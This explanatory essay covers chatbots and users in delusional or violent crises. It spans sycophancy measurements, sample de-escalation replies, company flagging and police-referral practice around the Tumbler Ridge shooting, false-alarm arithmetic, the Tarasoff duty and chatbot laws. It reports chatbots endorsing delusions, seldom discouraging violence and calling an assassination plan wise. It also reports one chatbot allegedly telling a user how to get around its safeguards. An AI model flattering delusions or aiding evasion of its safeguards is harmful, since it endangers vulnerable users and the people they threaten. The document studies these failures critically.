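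According to Jones Bell and Richardson, Google has trained Gemini not to agree with false beliefs and to "gently distinguish subjective experience from objective fact". Their announcement doesn't report any measured improvement. In *DelusionEval*, Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro but still often endorsed delusions.

In simulated conversations, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1 for sycophancy and for encouraging delusions. But when Anthropic had the models continue real conversations in which older versions of Claude might have been sycophantic, Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately in only 10% of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Some of these conversations may have needed no correction, because Anthropic had not selected ones that had definitely gone wrong. Even so, a model that behaves well from the first message may struggle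 to correct a conversation that has already gone wrong.

Anthropic explains the differences as a trade-off between warmth and pushback. It trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, found that users could experience this as excessive, and then reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5. An assistant that argues with everyone might protect a few deluded users but annoy people who only want a second opinion on a job application.

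### Why flat contradiction often fails

More pushback isn't always better for deluded users either. Aquilina and colleagues cite research on psychiatrists in acute care, who ask what a patient believes and how the belief affects them, but question it only cautiously. A patient who feels attacked may become defensive and stop trusting the doctor. A chatbot user can leave more easily than a patient can, by closing the app or opening a more agreeable one.

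In another of their simulations, a sleepless cybersecurity consultant thought that Claude Haiku 4.5 was becoming conscious. Claude told him that its helpful suggestion had been pattern matching and that his reliance on it was a warning sign. He replied that no machine would have shown "such specific care", and took the correction as further evidence. Claude didn't give in, but it told him "I can't be your lifeline" and offered almost no comfort. The simulated user had instructions to look for evidence of consciousness, so we can't estimate from this case how often contradiction fails.

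GPT-5.5 was warmer than Claude Haiku 4.5 without agreeing with the user. When a simulated user who was hurting herself said she wanted understanding, not fixing, GPT-5.5 replied that it could understand the pain "without agreeing that you should keep hurting yourself". It then suggested words she could use to ask a crisis line for company instead of advice. On the 0–2 scale for dismissing emotions, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.38 and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.71.

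### A reply to someone who fears her father

Suppose a woman who lives with her father writes late at night that he has hidden a microphone in the smoke alarm. Its light blinks whenever she speaks, he pretends not to know why, and she is going to make him stop tonight. A chatbot could reply:

> That sounds frightening, especially in your own home. I don't think the light shows that your dad is listening, because many smoke alarms blink to show they have power. I'm most worried about tonight. When you say you'll make him stop, are you thinking of hurting him? It would be safest to keep away from him for now. If you feel you might hurt him, the safest thing is to get out of the house and call the emergency services. Who could you ring right now? You could just say, "I'm scared and I don't want to be on my own." I can help you work out what else to tell them.

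The opening acknowledges her fear without agreeing about its cause. The reply then disagrees with her belief once, gives an ordinary explanation, and moves on. It doesn't say that her father could never spy on her, because the chatbot can't know that. OpenAI's sample reply about aircraft stealing thoughts can be more definite, since no aircraft can do this.

The chatbot then addresses the danger to her father by asking directly what she means and telling her to stay away from him. This protects him even if she doesn't accept the point about the alarm. In the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, chatbots seldom discouraged violence.

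The last lines give her a question she can answer without first deciding whether he is listening. They keep her talking, but mainly about reaching another person. The chatbot also doesn't ask for other signs of spying, promise that it will always be there, or tell her whether she is sane.

She might answer, "So he's got to you too." Repeating the facts about smoke alarms would probably start an argument. The chatbot could instead write, "I can see why you'd wonder about that. We don't have to agree about the alarm to keep you both safe tonight. Are you in the same room as him?"

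The reply follows the clinical advice, but nobody has tested this wording, and some clinicians would change it. One might wait until she is calmer to explain the light, while another might put the emergency number first. She could also close the app after the first line, and then even a good reply would not help her father.

### When a session ends

ChatGPT began showing break reminders during long chats in August 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces Mental Health Safeguards for ChatGPT* (2025). The case for these reminders is based partly on research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, The New York Times reported. Heavy use might cause harm, or people who are already struggling might use ChatGPT more.

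OpenAI hasn't said in its announcements whether people take breaks when reminded. A reminder is a minor interruption for someone finishing a report at midnight, but someone who believes he is on a secret mission can dismiss it just as easily.

A firmer option is to end the conversation. Claude can do this as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, but Anthropic tells it not to when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. Ending the chat would stop the chatbot from making things worse, but it would also leave the person alone with the plan and might feel like a rejection. Google takes a similar approach when Gemini detects a possible suicidal crisis, keeping the option to contact a helpline on the screen for the rest of the conversation.

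## Detecting danger and bringing in other people

Suppose a man writes to a chatbot, "My uncle won't be a problem after Saturday." The chatbot can urge him to call somebody, but it can't make him. If he has told nobody else, only the company that runs the chatbot can pass on a warning.

### From a flag to a phone call

OpenAI has published an account of what should happen next. Its software scans messages with classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models and blocklists. If these tools flag the man's message, trained staff read it and consider the surrounding conversation and any pattern in his earlier behaviour. The staff can dismiss the flag, pass it on for closer review or decide that he has broken the rules.

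The penalties include warnings and account bans, and he can appeal, according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026). A ban stops ChatGPT from encouraging him until he opens another account. But it doesn't warn the uncle, and the company can no longer see what the man is planning.

If the reviewers see signs of serious real-world harm, OpenAI investigates further and decides whether to tell the police. This depends on someone reading the flag in time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages. Jonathan Gavalas's father says that 38 flags at Google led to no intervention.

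OpenAI can also alert someone close to the user, mainly when the user may be at risk of self-harm. It may notify parents who have linked their account to a teenager's if reviewers find signs of acute distress. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that has let adults name a friend, relative or carer for the same purpose since May 2026. According to heise's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises*, OpenAI tells the contact only that the user discussed self-harm in a worrying way and shares no chat text. OpenAI aims to review these alerts in under an hour.

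A threat against the uncle doesn't appear to trigger such an alert. One reason to leave such threats out is that a man with a persecutory delusion may have named the relative he now fears. But excluding them leaves OpenAI with few options between warning the user and calling the police. ChatGPT shows users crisis line numbers, but OpenAI's published process doesn't include calling one on a user's behalf.

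The alerts to parents may also be unreliable. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group, posed as children in crisis and found that ChatGPT almost always failed to notify parents. The group's research is supporting a lawsuit against OpenAI, and its summary doesn't give the number of crises it simulated.

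### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

Authorities say that on 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and a teacher at a school before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), a report for the American broadcaster NPR.

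OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months earlier, in June 2025. The reason was "gun violence activity and planning", according to one lawsuit. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the messages. According to CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, some of them believed the messages pointed to real violence and wanted to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police.

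O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that, based on what it could see at the time, the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold. OpenAI also argued that an unannounced police visit can distress a young person, according to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. ChatGPT had no parental controls until that autumn.

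Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI says it discovered this account only after the police released her name, and then shared it with them. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that the company contacted them after the shooting, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*.

It is less clear what ChatGPT wrote to her. In September the magazine Mother Jones published an account in which the chatbot described violence in a classroom and told her how to get around its safeguards. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) notes that the article does not describe its sources. If the Mother Jones account is accurate, OpenAI's failure went well beyond not making a phone call. The published accounts don't appear to describe a romance or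 a delusion, so the case is better evidence about detection than about attachment.

The plaintiffs and OpenAI also disagree about who made the decision. Thirty complaints filed on 2 September allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended calling the RCMP, but that the team responsible for public relations overruled them. The plaintiffs make part of this claim "on information and belief". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that the head of that team was involved in the original decision. In his published reply, he does not deny that some employees wanted to call the police.

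British Columbia's government sued OpenAI in California on 21 September, arguing that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). This is possible, since the police would have had eight months to act, but nobody knows what they would have found or done. Lee (2026), in *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*, thinks the province's legal theory is new and faces real obstacles.

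OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. In the letter, O'Leary promised a direct line to Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. O'Leary also wrote that mental health experts now help with difficult cases, and that OpenAI no longer requires a user to have discussed a target, a means and a time before it makes a referral. O'Leary wrote that, under these criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025.

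According to the letter, work on the criteria began "several months ago", so OpenAI may have loosened them before the shooting. If so, the change came too late for a case that reviewers had already closed. The letter doesn't mention reviewing old cases. A company that lowers its threshold could do this with fairly little effort by starting with the accounts its staff had argued about.

### How dangerous is dangerous enough

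OpenAI's public wording about contacting the police has become firmer. In 2025 it wrote that it "may" go to the police if reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", Futurism reported. Since April 2026 it has said that "we notify law enforcement" when there is an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

Companies have a separate rule for emergencies in which the police ask for a user's data. OpenAI's is in a policy for government agencies (OpenAI, 2025), and Anthropic's is on a help page.

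| Company | When it may report a user unprompted | When it may answer an emergency request | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Danger of death or serious physical injury | More flexible criteria, published in February |
| Anthropic | Good-faith belief that disclosure is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or property | Possible imminent physical harm or death | Good-faith clause, in force since 8 July |
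| Google | No comparable threshold apparently published | Reasonable belief that it can prevent death or serious physical harm | Apparently none |

Anthropic's clause lets the company share conversations with the police at its own discretion, as Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reported when the policy came out, but it doesn't require the company to do so or specify when it will. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts two police referrals within six weeks, one of them over an alleged threat against Anthropic's chief executive, and finds no published threshold for either.

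OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or over two a day, according to Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). If ChatGPT still had 800 million weekly users, as it did a year earlier, that would be about one referral for every four million weekly users. The company gave no figure for earlier quarters and didn't disclose how many referrals led to an arrest. It has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. Police also make emergency requests to OpenAI, which are separate from these referrals. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 such requests for the first half of 2026.

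One referral in Florida shows the system working much as intended. In March 2026 a 25-year-old man began telling ChatGPT about a break-up, and he soon threatened to rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. Local police received two months of his messages in May, checked on the woman and found she had saved many harassing and threatening messages from him. He pleaded guilty to three felonies in August and received eight years' probation, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). He had told ChatGPT that he had bought guns, but his lawyer later said he owned none, according to 박's South Korean report, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (2026).

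The other evidence in that case made the messages easier to interpret. Rijo describes a harder case in Brazil, where a farmer spent 54 days in custody after allegedly discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack the police. The farmer denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that OpenAI handed over only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The Florida police also received only the user's messages.

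The chatbot's replies matter a great deal when it may have encouraged the plan. If investigators had seen only Jaswant Singh Chail's messages, they would have known that he called himself an assassin but not that his chatbot called the plan wise. Without the replies, investigators also can't tell whether a user started a violent story or followed the chatbot into one. OpenAI could disclose both sides of a conversation, though the replies might embarrass it in court.

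### A thousand false alarms for each real plan

False alarms are an even bigger problem here than in detecting psychosis, because planned attacks are much rarer. Suppose that one user in a million is planning an attack, and that a detector flags 99% of real planners (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99.9% of everyone else (its specificity). These numbers are invented, and no company has published figures this good.

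Among a million users, the detector will almost certainly flag the one planner. It will also flag 0.1% of the other 999,999, or about 1,000 people. The chance that a flagged person is really planning an attack is therefore

0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 1,000) ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand. With 800 million users, the detector would flag 792 of the 800 real planners and about 800,000 others. If this happened every week and a reviewer spent ten minutes on each person, the company would need about 3,800 full-time reviewers.

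Human review helps a great deal. If reviewers recognise 90% of the real planners and clear 99% of the others, they will send the police about 8,700 names, 713 of them real planners. Police might consider that ratio, about one in twelve, worth investigating. But the calculation assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the software's. In practice, both assess the same words, so they may well misjudge the same messages.

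False alarms would also be more common for some users, such as a crime novelist, a woman describing what she would like to do to an abusive husband, or a person with obsessive-compulsive disorder who is horrified by unwanted thoughts of stabbing a relative. They would lose some privacy when a stranger read their conversations, and the police might visit a few of them. Futurism also raised the danger of swatting, in which someone impersonates an enemy and makes threats so that the police will raid the enemy's home.

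A police visit might make matters worse for someone with a persecutory delusion. The man believes that his uncle is watching him and that nobody believes him. If two police officers arrive and quote his private messages, he will learn that somebody really was reading them.

Raising the threshold for contacting police would reduce these harms but miss more attacks. In 2025, OpenAI required evidence of credible and imminent planning before it would alert police. This presumably spared many people a police visit, but it also meant that OpenAI did not report Van Rootselaar.

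#### People who stop confiding

Users may also tell a chatbot less once they know that it might lead to a police report. Suppose a safe response turns back a share r of the planners who confide in a chatbot, and police reports stop a further share p. If a share q of planners stop confiding because of the reports, and nothing else stops them, reporting still prevents more attacks overall when

(1 − q)(r + p) > r

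which is the same as q < p ÷ (r + p). If good replies turn back 10% and reports stop another 30%, reporting is worthwhile unless more than 75% of planners go silent. If good replies turn back 30% and reports stop only 10%, the limit falls to 25%.

Nobody has measured any of these numbers. The formula also assumes that confiding in a chatbot helps. If the chatbot usually calls the plan wise, a planner who stops confiding in it may be less dangerous, though he is also harder to find.

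If chatbot companies report users to the police, people with no plan to hurt anyone may lose the most. Someone frightened by a violent thought might keep it to himself when talking about it would have helped. OpenAI gave privacy as its reason for not reporting suicidal users to the police, according to The Mainstream's *OpenAI Confirms ChatGPT Messages Could Be Sent To Police* (2025). A similar argument applies to users who are afraid they might hurt somebody.

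### The therapist's duty to protect

Therapists have faced a version of this problem since the 1970s. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they questioned him and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and about two months later he killed her.

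Her parents sued, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. People often call this the "duty to warn", but it can also mean telling the police or taking other steps. California has since limited the duty by statute to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim. Some other states require therapists to act on such threats, while others only allow them to.

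The argument for extending the duty to chatbot companies is that they can know what a therapist knows. If the man tells his therapist that he will kill his uncle on Saturday, the therapist may have to act. The uncle is in just as much danger if the man tells ChatGPT instead and an employee reads the message. CIPPIC objects that companies now decide whether to report, with no public accountability when they get it wrong. Van Dort also argues for a reporting law. Such a law would not have to require perfect prediction, since *Tarasoff* requires only reasonable care from therapists.

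But a therapist has met the patient, can ask what he meant and sees perhaps a few dozen people, while the company has only text from hundreds of millions of people, some of it fiction. It may not know who the uncle is or where he lives. Many threats of mass violence also have no particular target, and in 1980 the same California court found no duty to warn when a young offender had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighbourhood.

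A company that could be sued for failing to report, but not for reporting too much, would probably report far too much. Emily Laidlaw, a cybersecurity law expert at the University of Calgary, calls reporting every suspicion "just not workable" in The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026). Geist (2026), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, warns that holding companies liable for not reporting private conversations creates its own risks.

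Some evidence suggests that such a duty can backfire even among therapists. In a 2014 study, the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn had increased homicides by about 5%. Patients may have stopped talking about violence, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. This is one study, and states that passed such laws may have differed in other ways, but it gives some support to the worry that such a duty discourages people from confiding.

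A narrower duty seems easier to defend. It would begin only when a trained human reviewer had concluded that a particular user posed a serious danger to someone, which is roughly what the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege happened in June 2025. This would spare the police the software's false alarms. But a company could avoid the duty by employing no reviewers, so the law would also have to require competent review.

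Even a strict duty to report threats would not prevent every killing. In the Tarasoff case, the psychologist called the police, but his patient still killed Tatiana Tarasoff. A threat detector might have flagged nothing in Stein-Erik Soelberg's public chats, although a chatbot that refused to endorse his beliefs might still have helped.

### What the chatbot laws require

The best-known companion chatbot laws in force, in California and New York, are about self-harm. Neither requires a company to look for threats against other people, or to tell the police or a possible victim about them.

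| | California (SB 243) | New York (General Business Law, article 47) |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1 January 2026 | 5 November 2025 |
| Suicide and self-harm | Operator must have a protocol that includes referring users to crisis services | Operator must make reasonable efforts to detect such statements and refer users to crisis services |
| Harm to others | Not covered | Not covered |
| Reminders that the chatbot is not human | At least every three hours for known minors; for others, a notice if they could be misled | At the start and at least every three hours |
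| Enforcement | Injured users can sue | State attorney general |

From July 2027, California will also require operators to report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. These reports will show how often a chatbot displayed a helpline number, but not whether anyone called it.

The reminders might have done little for Chail or Gavalas, since their chatbots had reportedly told them the same thing. A referral to a crisis line might help a man who writes that he wants to die, but neither law requires one if he writes only about stopping his uncle. Other American states have passed chatbot laws with different definitions and starting dates.

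Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34 four months after Tumbler Ridge. Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026) explains that it would give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly and create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce new rules for online services. British Columbia had asked for a requirement that these companies report violent content to the police, but the bill as introduced doesn't include one, according to Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, thinks Ottawa also needs to go further on sycophancy, insauga's *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* (2026) reports. A sycophancy rule would be hard to write and enforce, but it could cover a reply like "He is watching you", which a reporting rule would not.

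### What clinicians and families can do

A doctor or relative can often learn things by asking the patient that a company's reviewers can't. They could start by asking which chatbot he uses, how late at night he uses it, whether it has a name, and what it has said about his worries and his family. A doctor should also ask whether it has told him that he isn't ill, and whether he has talked to it about hurting anyone. If the patient agrees, they can read some of the conversation together.

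It helps if doctors ask about chatbot use with curiosity. If a patient sees the chatbot as his closest friend and thinks the doctor is about to take it away, he is likely to hide how he really uses it and say, for example, that he uses it for recipes.

When a patient has recovered, he and his doctor can plan for the next episode. Morrin's group has proposed a digital advance statement, in which a person who is well records how a chatbot should respond if warning signs return. The man might save something like this in the chatbot's permanent instructions:

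> When I was ill in the past, I was certain that relatives were spying on me. If I write about being watched, or about not needing sleep, don't help me look for evidence. Remind me that I wrote this when I was well, and suggest that I ring my sister or the clinic. If I talk about hurting someone, tell me to keep away from them and call the emergency services.

The statement names the clinic as well as his sister because he may come to believe that she is part of the plot. He can delete the instructions when he becomes ill, or open a different chatbot. The model may also follow the instructions less reliably after hundreds of messages, or apply them when he makes an ordinary complaint about a nosy neighbour.

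No published trial appears to have tested such a statement with a chatbot. The evidence is better for advance statements about psychiatric treatment. In 2016, de Jong and colleagues reviewed randomised trials and found that these statements reduced compulsory hospital admissions by about 23%. But in those trials the statements guided human staff, who could notice if a patient had torn one up.

Unless there is immediate danger, it is probably better for families to reduce the person's isolation before removing the chatbot, although they often want to remove it immediately. He may have nobody else to talk to after midnight, and separation is an unreliable cure even in folie à deux, where two people share a delusion. A sister could start by coming for dinner twice a week, or by calling around the time he usually starts typing. She could then suggest leaving the phone in the kitchen overnight,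 which would also protect his sleep. This advice draws on what clinicians know about psychosis and loneliness. Nobody seems to have compared gradual withdrawal from a chatbot with a sudden ban, or either with doing nothing.

When he talks about his uncle, she can tell him that she sees it differently without having to win the argument. She can also say that he looks exhausted and that she would like to go with him to the doctor.

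If she finds a threat, such as a message about Saturday, she should make sure the uncle knows and stays away, rather than wait to see whether more dinners help. She should call the emergency services if an attack could be close, and avoid confronting her brother alone. If she can do it safely, she should keep a copy of the whole conversation, including the chatbot's replies, since the company may give the police only his messages.
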